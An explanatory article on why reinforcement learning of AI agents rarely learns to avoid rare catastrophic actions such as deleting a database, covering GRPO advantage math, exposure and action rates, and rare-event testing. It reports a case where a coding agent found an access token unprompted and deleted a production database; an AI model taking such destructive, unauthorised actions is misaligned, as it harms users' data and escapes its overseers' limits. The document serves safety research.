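# Training AI agents to avoid rare catastrophic actions

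## Why severe harmful actions escape ordinary agent training

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending requests to other services. Developers improve these agents with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make well-graded behaviour more likely. This method can only grade behaviour that occurs, so an agent that wipes a user's data once in ten thousand attempts produces very few graded examples of the mistake. An agent may also never make the mistake in training and still make it after release. Work on this problem draws on ordinary reinforcement learning, the statistics of rare events, and an older discussion in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend)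 about failures that are unacceptable even once.

### How an agent learns from its attempts

A language model takes in text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. A developer turns the model into an agent by wrapping it in a program called a scaffold. The scaffold carries out any tool call in the model's output, such as a shell command, a file edit or a web request, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This loop repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit. *SWE-RM* (2025), which trained an agent on software-engineering problems, allowed up to 100 such turns and a context of 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including all its actions and observations. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which for a language-model agent is the model's probabilities over what it writes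 and which tools it calls.

A reward function scores each rollout when it ends. For a coding task, the score usually depends on whether the finished program passes a set of tests. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the reward reflects only the final outcome and every intermediate task reward is zero, so individual commands are not scored separately.

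Training converts these numbers into changes to the model's parameters, the adjustable values inside it, written θ. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the usual family of methods, policy-gradient methods, to one pattern:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The advantage A is how much better or worse the rollout scored than a baseline. The update makes the action more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and it is larger when A is further from zero.

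Without a baseline, an update using rewards of 0 or 1 would push up every action in a successful rollout, relevant or not, and would never push any action down. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action reduces the variance of the update from one batch of rollouts to the next. The expected update stays the same because the probabilities of all possible actions sum to one, so the extra pushes cancel on average.

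The formula also applies only to actions that the policy has sampled. An action that appears in no rollout contributes no term, so its probability changes only as a side effect of updates to other actions.

Methods differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a separate network to predict the baseline. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without that network. It samples several rollouts of the same task and scores each against the others:

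A = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In a group of eight rollouts where six pass the tests (reward 1) and two fail (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing rollout therefore gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failing one gets −1.73, so each rollout with the rarer result has more weight in the update. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and, as *ASTRA* (2026) notes, the group yields no gradient.

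In standard GRPO, every token of a rollout is assigned that rollout's advantage. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives this same formulation for a model that uses tools. If one of the six passing rollouts had emptied a database, and the reward function checked only the tests, the command that emptied it would also get +0.58, and training would reinforce the deletion. A reward function that detects the damage and subtracts a penalty fixes this, but only for rollouts in which the damage occurs.

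GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping rule. Once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its value at sampling time, moving it further in the same direction does not improve the training objective. One bad rollout therefore has a limited effect on the policy, however severe the harm it contains.

### Catastrophic actions and dangerous states

A catastrophic action, such as deleting the only copy of a database, causes severe harm that nobody can undo. Whether a command is catastrophic depends on where the agent runs it. Running `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, is routine on a scratch directory but would destroy a customer's only records if run on the folder that holds them. The danger may not be obvious from the user's wording either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which reports training against data-destructive actions, says that simple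 instructions like "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" can conceal dangerous operations.

A dangerous state is one in which a catastrophic action is available and has some appeal. Suppose an agent has to repair a failing database migration, a script that changes how a database stores its records. The machine holds a password for the live database, no backup exists, and the quickest way to make the tests pass is to drop all the tables and recreate them. An agent without the password would not be in a dangerous state, because it could not delete the live data. Nor would an agent that had the password but only needed to correct a spelling mistake on a web page, because deleting the data would not help with that task.

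In April 2026 a coding agent found an access token on a user's machine and deleted a production database at the cloud provider Railway. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that nobody had told the agent to delete anything, and that Railway's interface ran the deletion immediately with no way to undo it. Railway later recovered the data, so the case falls just short of the definition of a severe harmful action.

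Two probabilities describe how often a catastrophic action happens. The exposure rate, h, is the share of tasks that bring the agent into a dangerous state. The conditional action rate, q, is the probability that the agent takes the catastrophic action once it is there. Their product is the catastrophe rate, the probability of a catastrophic action per rollout:

p = h × q

The split matters because h and q have different causes. The exposure rate, h, depends mostly on the tasks and permissions that people give the agent, though the agent's own conduct can add to it, as when the agent in the Railway case found the token on its own. The conditional action rate, q, depends on the policy and is the rate that training has to lower. A catastrophe rate of 1 in 10,000 could come from an agent that meets danger in 1% of its tasks and deletes the data in 1% of those, or from an agent that meets danger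 in 1 in 10,000 tasks and deletes the data every time. In new surroundings where every task is dangerous, the first agent would delete data in 1% of its tasks and the second in all of them.

### A coding agent with fixed numbers

To make the later choices comparable, we use a single example in which a developer trains a coding agent with GRPO. Each training step uses 128 tasks with 8 rollouts per task, or 1,024 rollouts, so the full run of 500 steps produces 512,000. These sizes are realistic. *ProRL Agent* (2026) also used 8 rollouts per task, though with a smaller batch of 32. *SWE-RM* also used 1,024 rollouts per step, with 64 problems, 16 rollouts per problem, and an objective related to GRPO.

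In the example, 1% of the tasks contain a dangerous state, and every rollout of such a task enters it, so h is 0.01. The agent destroys data in 1% of those rollouts, so q is 0.01 and p is 0.0001. If these rates stayed constant during training, about 5,120 rollouts would enter a dangerous state and about 51 would contain the catastrophic action, roughly one every ten steps. The example assumes that the reward function catches every catastrophic action, so rarity is the only obstacle.

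An agent with this catastrophe rate would look excellent by ordinary measures. If each deletion were penalized one point of reward, the same as failing the task, deletions would lower the average reward by only 0.0001, too little for a developer to notice in a chart of average performance. But across a million user tasks with the same mix of dangers, the agent would destroy data about a hundred times.

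Fifty-one examples are few, but they exist. With other values of h and q there may be none at all, and for different reasons:

| Situation during training | h | q | Expected catastrophic actions in 512,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does it rarely | 1% | 1% | about 51 |
| The agent could do it but never does | 1% | 1 in a million | about 0.005 |
| The dangerous state never arises | 0 | unknown | 0 |

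If the agent takes the harmful action rarely, the training data contain a few examples of it, and a developer can try to increase their share. But an agent with a conditional action rate of one in a million will almost certainly get through the whole run without a single deletion, so the penalty is never applied. The developer has over five thousand rollouts in which the agent faced the temptation and declined. These are some evidence of good conduct, but they are too few to distinguish a rate of one in a million from a rate of zero. Adding more tasks of the same sort would help only if their number grew enormously.

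If the dangerous state never arises during training, the log also shows zero deletions, but that count provides no information about q. The agent might always leave a live database intact, or it might drop the tables every time. Training can easily miss the dangerous state because developers train agents in sealed simulators where there may be nothing of value to destroy, and customers then connect the same agents to real systems. Adding rollouts of the existing tasks doesn't help, so someone has to build the dangerous state first.

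### Average performance and the single failure

The problem predates language-model agents. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described it in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), where he defined a catastrophe as an event that one would not accept even once. His example was a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

In Christiano's model, an agent acts in a series of episodes, each producing a transcript and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developer can consult an oracle, such as a human reviewer, that judges whether any transcript, real or invented, is catastrophic. In real operation there is no time to consult it, and one catastrophic transcript counts as failure. Christiano evaluates a learning method by its probability of catastrophic failure and its total reward if it doesn't fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning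 combines the two into a single average, so slightly better work on common tasks can offset a rare disaster.

According to Christiano, conventional machine learning typically cannot reliably avoid catastrophes without strong statistical assumptions. Good results on a sample of episodes are evidence of average performance on similar episodes. They are much weaker evidence about a situation the sample may have missed, and weaker still if that situation is more common in deployment.

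He also described a batch version, in which the learner first gets a large number of training episodes and is judged only on its catastrophe rate afterwards. This is close to how developers train agents today. *ASTRA*, for example, gives each training instance its own isolated simulator. A deletion inside a simulator harms nobody, so a developer can allow any number of them, but it is difficult to get enough.

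With unlimited access to the oracle, Christiano would search all possible environments before each episode for one in which the agent produces a catastrophic transcript, add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until the search finds nothing. For a competent learner the procedure ends, because the number of additions cannot exceed the time needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy plus the number of episodes. But it is impractical because the search is exponentially large. Christiano proposed replacing the search with an adversary, a second system that learns to construct environments in which the agent fails, but said he did not expect this to work alone.

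The scheme assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does, and a reader of the post objected to this assumption. If the oracle judges outcomes alone, a sufficiently hostile environment can produce a bad outcome no matter how the agent acts. Christiano's criteria partly answer this objection, since a transcript should count only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision on observations it could reasonably have had to handle. Defining the catastrophe by the action, as above, has the same effect, so a disk that fails by itself doesn't count against the agent.

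The same reader doubted that explicit training against catastrophes was necessary, since even a modestly capable agent that accepts human correction should know enough to avoid them. The Railway incident seems to count against that view. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* takes its headline from the agent's account after the deletion, which suggests that the agent had instructions not to do it. The deletion did happen, though a language model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted.

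Christiano later argued in *Low-stakes alignment* that good average performance is enough when the stakes are low. He calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. The developer can then train on whatever decisions come up. A new kind of input causes some mistakes, but retraining corrects them and the total harm stays small.

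In the formal version, the model's total loss must exceed a well-aligned model's by no more than an amount proportional to ρ × k × √T, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the number of decisions made before training catches up, and T is the total number of decisions. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the bound on average excess loss per decision shrinks over time. The bound is useful only if ρ × k, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. The proof also requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks don't have, so Christiano offers a heuristic argument for them.

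Most of a coding agent's mistakes are low-stakes in this sense. A clumsy function or a failed test does little harm, and the next round of training can correct it. But when the agent deletes a database, ρ is the value of all the data in it. Suppose the developer of the example agent retrains it after every 100,000 customer tasks, and those tasks contain the same share of dangerous states as in training. At a catastrophe rate of 1 in 10,000, ten customers lose their data before the first correction, and the developer has ten examples to learn from.

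## Calculate whether training will ever see the action

With rough estimates of h and q, a developer can work out before training how many catastrophic actions the run will contain and how many of them will change the policy. Under GRPO, a run can contain catastrophic actions without any of them changing the policy.

### Expected counts

The running example has about 51 catastrophic actions in 500 steps, or about 0.1 per step. But GRPO compares rollouts of the same task, so the developer also has to count groups. An informative group is one in which at least one rollout, but not all, contains the catastrophic action. Only in such a group does the penalty lower some rollouts relative to others. All eight rollouts of a dangerous task leave the data intact with probability 0.99^8, or 92.3%, and the chance that all eight delete it is negligible. A dangerous task's group is therefore informative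 with probability

1 − 0.99^8 ≈ 7.7%

Each step has an average of 1.28 dangerous tasks, which gives about 0.1 informative groups per step. The whole run samples 64,000 groups, of which 640 come from dangerous tasks and about 50 are informative. About 96% of the informative groups contain exactly one deletion. The informative groups fall in roughly 47 of the 500 steps, and the penalty has no effect in the other steps.

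If q is one in a million, the expected number of deletions in the run is 0.005. The developer would need 100 million rollouts, or about 195 runs of this size, to expect one deletion.

An agent that meets danger in 1 in 10,000 tasks and deletes the data every time also makes about 51 deletions during its run. But in every group with a deletion, all eight rollouts deleted the data, so the penalty cancels out and the run has no informative groups.

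### Why the average update is weak

A softmax policy gives each action a score, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z_a) / sum of exp(z_b) over all actions b

Language models choose tokens this way. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the effect of a single sample on the logits. If the policy samples action c with advantage A, and η is the learning rate, then

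Δz_c = η (1 − π(c)) A

Δz_o = −η π(o) A, for every other action o

Suppose deletion has a probability of 1% and the agent samples it with an advantage of −1. The deletion's logit falls by 0.99η, nearly the most possible at that advantage. If the agent samples a different action with an advantage of +1, the deletion's logit falls by only 0.01η. Training therefore corrects a sampled deletion strongly, but the agent samples one in only 1 of every 100 attempts.

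To find the average update to the deletion's logit, weight each possible sample by its probability. Call the deletion a and write A(a) for its true advantage, Q(a) − V, where Q(a) is the expected reward after taking it and V is the policy's average reward. The policy samples the deletion with probability π(a), which contributes η π(a)(1 − π(a)) A(a). The other actions contribute −η π(a) times the sum of π(b)A(b) over every b except a. True advantages average to zero under the policy, so that sum equals −π(a)A(a). Adding the two contributions leaves

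average Δz_a = η π(a) (Q(a) − V)

The average update thus shrinks as the action's probability, q, falls. If keeping the data earns a reward of 1 and deleting it earns 0, the average update when q is 1% is 0.01 × (0 − 0.99), or about −0.01, times the learning rate. When q is one in a million, it is about −0.000001 times the learning rate, which is ten thousand times weaker, although the deletion is just as bad.

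*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves the equivalent result for problems with many states. The gradient on an action's logit in a given state is proportional to the share of time the policy spends in that state, times the action's probability there, times its advantage. The first two factors correspond to h and q, so the average update is proportional to the catastrophe rate. The paper also gives an example in which training never reaches one of the states. The gradient there is exactly zero, so training can settle on a policy that is optimal in every other state but wrong in that one.

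The analysis assumes that every state has separate logits. On that assumption, only the 50 or so dangerous tasks with informative groups would teach the agent anything directly about deletion, and the other 590 would not. But a language model computes all its logits from shared parameters, so a correction on one database task can carry over to another. The formula can't predict how much carries over, so that has to be measured.

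### Why the estimate is noisy

Training estimates the average update from a batch, and for a rare event this estimate is poor. In N independent rollouts the expected number of catastrophic actions is Np, with a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error, which for small p is about

1 / √(Np)

*Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives the relative error of plain counting as about 1/√(Np), where N is the number of rollouts and p is the probability that a rollout contains the action. In the running example, Np is about 0.1 per step, so the relative error of the estimated penalty is about 300%. Over the whole run it falls to 14%. Reducing it to 10% would take a million rollouts, almost two full runs, all with the same policy, but training updates the policy after every step.

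Most of the penalty estimates behind the 300% error are exactly zero, because the batch contains no deletion in about 91% of the example's steps. In the rest, the estimate is around ten times too high. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) makes the general point that, with plain sampling, the most likely estimate of a tiny probability is zero unless the sample is huge, and that zero is a large error relative to the probability itself. A heavier penalty does not reduce the relative error, because it multiplies the average and the scatter of the estimates by the same factor.

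### Groups in which every reward is equal

The count of informative groups is a special case of a known weakness of GRPO. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, consider rewards with two possible values and show that all g rollouts in a group get the same reward with probability

(1 − x)^g + x^g

where x is the probability of one of the two outcomes. Swapping x and 1 − x leaves the formula unchanged, so it applies to rare failures as well as rare successes. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) proves that the gradient vanishes in such groups, whether every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong. For groups of eight, *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2% provide a signal when the success rate is between 20% and 80%. The corresponding figure for deletions in the running example is 7.7%.

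Doubling the group size only halves the probability below which most groups provide no signal. Aphale and Liu calculate this threshold as 8.3% for groups of 8, 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32. The developer would need about 69 rollouts per task for half of the dangerous tasks' groups to be informative at a q of 1%, and about 690,000 at a q of one in a million.

Groups with equal rewards are common in practice. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) logged 16,882 steps of a GRPO run on mathematics problems, with groups of eight, and found groups with equal rewards in 58.77% of steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn to call tools, which is closer to the running example. Up to 80% of prompts gave no gradient, even after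 single-turn prompts that were too easy or too hard had been removed. Aphale and Liu calculated their figure of 85%, for a coding model whose success rate had dropped to 2%, from the formula rather than by counting groups.

Liu and colleagues also found that once every rollout of a prompt was correct, the chance that every rollout would be correct again at the next pass through the data was above 0.8 for single-turn tasks and above 0.9 for multi-turn tasks, through most of training. They use this to skip such prompts and save computation. But a rate of 0.9 is weak evidence that an agent is safe. In the running example, an agent that deletes the data in 1% of its attempts still has a 92% chance that none of its rollouts of the dangerous task will delete the data at the next pass.

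*TRCA* (2026), which deals with agents on long tasks, points out that rollouts in a zero-variance group earn equal rewards but may differ widely in their intermediate steps. In the database task, one rollout might make a backup first while another types the command to drop the tables and cancels it at the confirmation prompt. If both then pass the tests, a reward based on the final outcome is the same for both.

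Work on safety training has run into the same problem. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that GRPO gets a direct safety signal only from groups that mix safe and unsafe responses, and that the chance of a mixed group approaches zero as the model becomes consistently safe or consistently unsafe. The paper treats consistently safe responses as saturation on prompts the model already handles, and consistently unsafe responses as the more serious case. *CHASE* (2026), which trains models to refuse harmful requests, describes safety-aligned models as too confident for GRPO to improve. For some prompts, its GRPO-trained model did not refuse in any sample, so a second model had to write the refusals.

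An agent that almost always acts safely is also a serious problem for training when its rare failures are irreversible. An agent that deletes a database in one of every hundred dangerous tasks still needs training, even though a model that answers one harmful question in a hundred might count as nearly finished. GRPO gives the agent about as little to learn from as it gives the model.

### Updates that miss the rare action

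A group with no deletion can still produce an update, because its rollouts often differ in whether they pass the tests. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often an update misses a rare kind of rollout in this way. They were concerned with unusual correct solutions, mostly to mathematics problems. Let μ be the probability that a rollout is correct and τ the smaller probability that it belongs to the rare correct kind. A group of N rollouts then produces an update without containing the rare kind with probability

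(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that the group contains no rollouts of the rare kind. The other two terms remove groups whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, because those groups produce no update.

The same calculation works for deletions if the roles of success and failure are swapped. If a quarter of the rollouts on dangerous tasks fail, counting a deletion as a failure, and 1% delete the data, then 10% of groups of eight produce no update, 82% produce an update but contain no deletion, and just under 8% contain a deletion. As group size increases, the second figure at first gets worse, rising from 36% for groups of two to 84% for groups of 16, but it falls to 8% for groups of 256. This is because small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include a deletion.

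In the 82% of groups that miss the deletion, its probability still changes a little. In the simplified model that Plyusov and colleagues use, training changes the logit of an unsampled action by an amount proportional to that action's probability and to the probability-weighted total reward of the sampled actions. The logit goes down if that total is positive and up if it is negative. The change doesn't depend on whether the unsampled action is harmful, so it is the same for a rare deletion as for an equally rare decision to stop and ask the user.

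Plyusov and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with several group sizes and measured the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. This share was 70.5% before training, 75.0% after training with groups of 2, 64.1% with groups of 8 and 70.1% with groups of 32. The intermediate size lost the most rare solutions. This was a single sweep on one model, and the theory does not predict which group size is worst.

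The probability formulas also apply to rare failures, because they are the same whether the rare outcome is a correct solution or a deletion. But the measured frequencies depend on how hard the problems were for a particular model, so they can't be reused for deletions. Those experiments also don't show that rare deletions would become even rarer, as rare solutions did. Some measurements even have the opposite meaning for failures. *Train Less, Learn More* found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and the model's relative performance, so a larger share went with a weaker model. For an agent on dangerous tasks, a large share of groups with no deletion is the desired result.

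Methods that help an agent learn rare solutions can also weaken its training against rare failures. Plyusov and colleagues protect rare solutions by multiplying each group's advantages by (1 − success rate)^γ, usually with γ at 0.5, which reduces the weight of groups where most rollouts succeed. A group with one deletion and seven good rollouts has a success rate of 7/8, so this weighting would cut its update to about 35% of normal size. A developer who adopts the method to improve an agent's mathematics would also weaken its training against deletion.

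### How success removes the signal

When q is small, the chance that a group of eight is informative is about 8q, so informative groups become rarer as training lowers q. If q stayed constant at 1%, the running example would have about 50 informative groups in 500 steps. It would have about five at 0.1% and about 0.5 at 0.01%. An agent with a q of 0.1% would still destroy data about ten times in a million customer tasks. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can keep the update from each informative group large, but it doesn't make these groups more frequent.

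Even with exact gradients, progress slows as q shrinks. For a policy with two actions, delete and keep, whose rewards differ by D, one update lowers q by about 2ηD × q². One factor of q comes from the weak average gradient derived above, and the other comes from the softmax, in which a small probability moves in proportion to its size. So 1/q grows by the same amount, 2ηD, at every step. Halving q from 1% to 0.5% raises 1/q from 100 to 200, and the next halving takes twice as long. Getting from 1% to one in a million takes about ten thousand times as long as the first halving.

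*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) derives a bound with the same squared probability for a bad action in a larger constructed problem, so the result is not limited to the two-action case. Mei and colleagues prove that for learning rates up to 1 and large enough t, the shortfall from the best policy after t steps is at least a constant divided by t. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that the 1/t rate is tight for any constant learning rate, so raising the learning rate does not avoid it.

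Mei and colleagues find that training is faster with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. The policy then converges exponentially fast, but to a target where every action keeps some probability. With a reward gap of 1 and a bonus weight of 0.1, the two-action agent eventually deletes the data in about one in 22,000 dangerous situations. If its initial probability of deleting the data were one in a million, this training would make deletion more likely.

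### Choosing a method from h and q

The developer can calculate the expected number of informative groups in the planned run, and the number expected if every task were dangerous. If the first number is large, ordinary sampling may be enough. If only the second is large, the agent needs to encounter dangerous situations more often. The developer can oversample, giving existing dangerous tasks a larger share of each batch, or force the state by starting rollouts inside newly built dangerous situations. Oversampling suits a task pool that already has many different dangerous tasks, because with only six it would repeat the same six.

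If both numbers are close to zero, adding more dangerous situations won't help, because the agent nearly always makes the same choice. The developer then needs off-policy data, which are actions chosen by something other than the policy being trained. These would be examples of deletion if the agent never deletes, or examples of safe behavior if it always does.

Nobody has established how many informative groups are enough. The table uses the running example's 64,000 groups of eight, and its description of several informative groups per step as ample is a judgement.

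| h | q | Informative groups in the run | If every task were dangerous | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | about 3,600 | about 36,000 | Ordinary sampling |
| 1% | 1% | about 50 | about 4,900 | Oversample dangerous tasks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | about 4 | about 36,000 | Force the state |
| 0 | unknown | 0 | unknown | Force the state, then measure q |
| 1% | 1 in a million | about 0.005 | about 0.5 | Off-policy examples of the deletion |
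| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0 | 0 | Off-policy examples of safe conduct |

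## Measure how often the agent takes the action

The calculations so far took h and q as given, but a developer has to estimate them, before training to choose a method and afterwards to check whether q fell. The log of the training run is a poor substitute for a separate test, because it combines results from hundreds of slightly different agents.

### Plain counting

The simplest test runs one fixed version of the agent on N randomly chosen tasks and divides the number of catastrophic actions by N. If the count is zero, the estimate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. An agent with catastrophe rate p gets through N independent rollouts without a catastrophe with probability (1 − p)^N, which is about e^(−Np) when p is small. Setting this to 5% gives

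p = ln(20) / N ≈ 3 / N

If an agent completes N rollouts without taking the catastrophic action, we can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3/N, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that result. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 at this confidence level takes 30,000 rollouts without the action, and claiming a rate below one in a million takes three million. If the agent takes the action once, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, so 30,000 rollouts would support only a rate below 1.6 in 10,000.

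Measuring h and q separately takes far fewer rollouts. In the running example, the danger is a property of the task, so the developer can estimate h by inspecting tasks without running the agent. If h is 1%, then 300 rollouts of dangerous tasks with no deletions bound q at 1% and p at 1 in 10,000. Plain counting would need a hundred times as many rollouts to get the same bound on p. If q were 1% before training, the developer would see about 30 deletions in 3,000 rollouts of dangerous tasks and could estimate q at 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. If another 3,000 after training contained no deletions, q would be below 0.1%, roughly a tenfold improvement or better. Showing that q is below one in a million would still take three million rollouts of dangerous tasks.

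### What breaks the bound

The rule of three assumes independent rollouts. Suppose the 30,000 rollouts come from 3,750 tasks with eight rollouts each. If some tasks always lead the agent to delete the data and the others never do, seven of every eight rollouts add no information. The effective N is then 3,750 and the bound is 8 in 10,000. Correlation between tasks that share a template or a code repository reduces the effective N further.

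The 3/N bound also assumes that the tester notices every catastrophe. If the detector catches only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(sN), so missing half the deletions doubles the bound. The tester can estimate s by planting known deletions in the logs, although these may be easier to spot than real ones.

If the test has too small a share of dangerous tasks, the developer can correct for that once the real h is known, but they can't correct for a kind of dangerous state that the test leaves out entirely.

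Repeated testing weakens the claim too. An agent whose true rate is 1 in 10,000 passes the 30,000-rollout test one time in twenty. A developer who keeps retraining and retesting until a version passes has a 40% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, even if no version is better than the first.

### Oversampling danger in the test

A tester who can guess which tasks are dangerous can include more of them and correct for the excess afterwards. This is importance sampling. Each task gets an importance weight, the ratio of its natural probability to the probability with which the tester drew it:

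estimated p = (1/N) × sum of w(x) · c(x), where w(x) = P(x) / D(x)

Here x is a task, and c(x) is 1 if the rollout contained a catastrophic action and 0 if not. P(x) is the task's probability in normal use, and D(x) is its probability in the test. The weights make the estimate correct on average even if the tester's guesses are wrong, as long as D(x) is above zero for every task the agent might fail.

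Suppose the developer of the example agent makes half of the test tasks dangerous. Each dangerous task gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each ordinary task gets a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. In 10,000 rollouts, about 5,000 use dangerous tasks and about 50 contain a deletion, so the estimated deletion rate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 1 in 10,000. The relative error is about 14%. Plain counting would need all 512,000 rollouts of the training run to get the same error.

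The estimate becomes unreliable if the tester guesses wrong about which tasks are ordinary. One deletion in a task that the tester took to be ordinary would add 1.98/10,000 to the estimate and triple it. If such deletions exist but are so rare that none turns up, the estimate is too low and the tester can't tell from the data.

A task adds P(x)² f(x) / D(x) to the variance, where f(x) is the agent's probability of failing on it. The variance is therefore smallest when D(x) is proportional to P(x) times the square root of f(x), so for the same P(x), a task with four times the failure probability should be drawn twice as often. A tester who knew f(x) would not need the test, so in practice the tester has to approximate f(x).

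### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) approximated f by training a neural network to predict failures. Their simulated agents either drove a car, failing if it hit a wall, or controlled a humanoid body, failing if it fell. After about 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Fitting a predictor to that agent's own falls would have taken more episodes than training the agent.

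They used earlier versions of the agent instead, which failed more often. Training had already produced data on each run's starting condition, how far training had got, and whether the agent failed. The predictor only needs to get the relative danger of the starting conditions right, because only that affects which ones the tester draws. Relative danger stays the same if weaker agents fail a hundred times more often from every starting condition.

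To find a failure, the researchers sampled many starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling, with the predictor determining how likely each starting condition was to be drawn. The search figures below are medians over five agents, and the estimation figures are for estimating the true rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

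| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | 14 times | 34 times |

The gain is much smaller for estimation because a search can stop at one failure, whereas an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion. But it still matters in practice. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid agents from different points in training, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no way to rank those 36. Using the predictor-based estimate, they chose an agent that was over three times more reliable than the one chosen by random testing.

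They also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This often worked and takes almost no work to set up, but for one humanoid agent it found no failures even though the agent still had some. For the coding agent, this would mean rerunning the fifty or so database tasks on which it deleted data. If it deleted nothing this time, it might only have learned to avoid deleting data on those particular tasks.

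For a coding agent, the starting condition would be the task and the state of the machine, and the predictor would be trained on deletions by earlier checkpoints. It is less clear here that weaker versions fail in related ways. Falling over comes from a lack of skill, which training reduces gradually. But an early checkpoint of a coding agent might delete a database through a clumsy command, and a later one because it has become good at finding passwords. Testers who relied on a predictor trained on the early deletions would then test the wrong tasks.

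Later methods also adjust what happens during an episode, not just its starting condition. *Accelerated Policy Evaluation* (2021) treats the environment as an adversary that learns to make rare events more likely, then corrects for this with importance weights. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso et al., 2022) does something similar with probabilities that depend on the current state, because older adaptive methods worked poorly on long episodes. The corrections require knowing each event's original probability, which is a reasonable assumption in a driving simulator but hard to satisfy for a coding agent that interacts with users and websites.

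### Probabilities too small to sample

A language model computes a probability for every token, so a tester can sometimes learn about an output that never appears. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a small transformer language model ranks a particular token first when given random text. The experiments used models with one, two or four layers and eight simple distributions of text. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples per distribution, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

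Two of the methods used importance sampling, with the model's gradients (which show how a change to the input would change the output) guiding the search towards inputs that favour the target token. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns n real samples into n² artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the token, so it doesn't have to find inputs that favour it. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the decomposition. Simply fitting a bell curve did barely better than always guessing the same number.

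Wu and Hilton remain interested in the weaker approach because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given output is computationally infeasible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found faults in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and so estimated the probability as zero. The decomposition tended to overestimate because it treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they may not be. They proposed adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. For example, a one-in-a-million chance can be split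 into six successive one-in-ten chances. At each level, the algorithm keeps the activations that came closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and measures what share reaches the next level. This method was usually more accurate than the decomposition when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. The decomposition could do better when underestimates were penalized much more, as they would be in a check for catastrophic actions.

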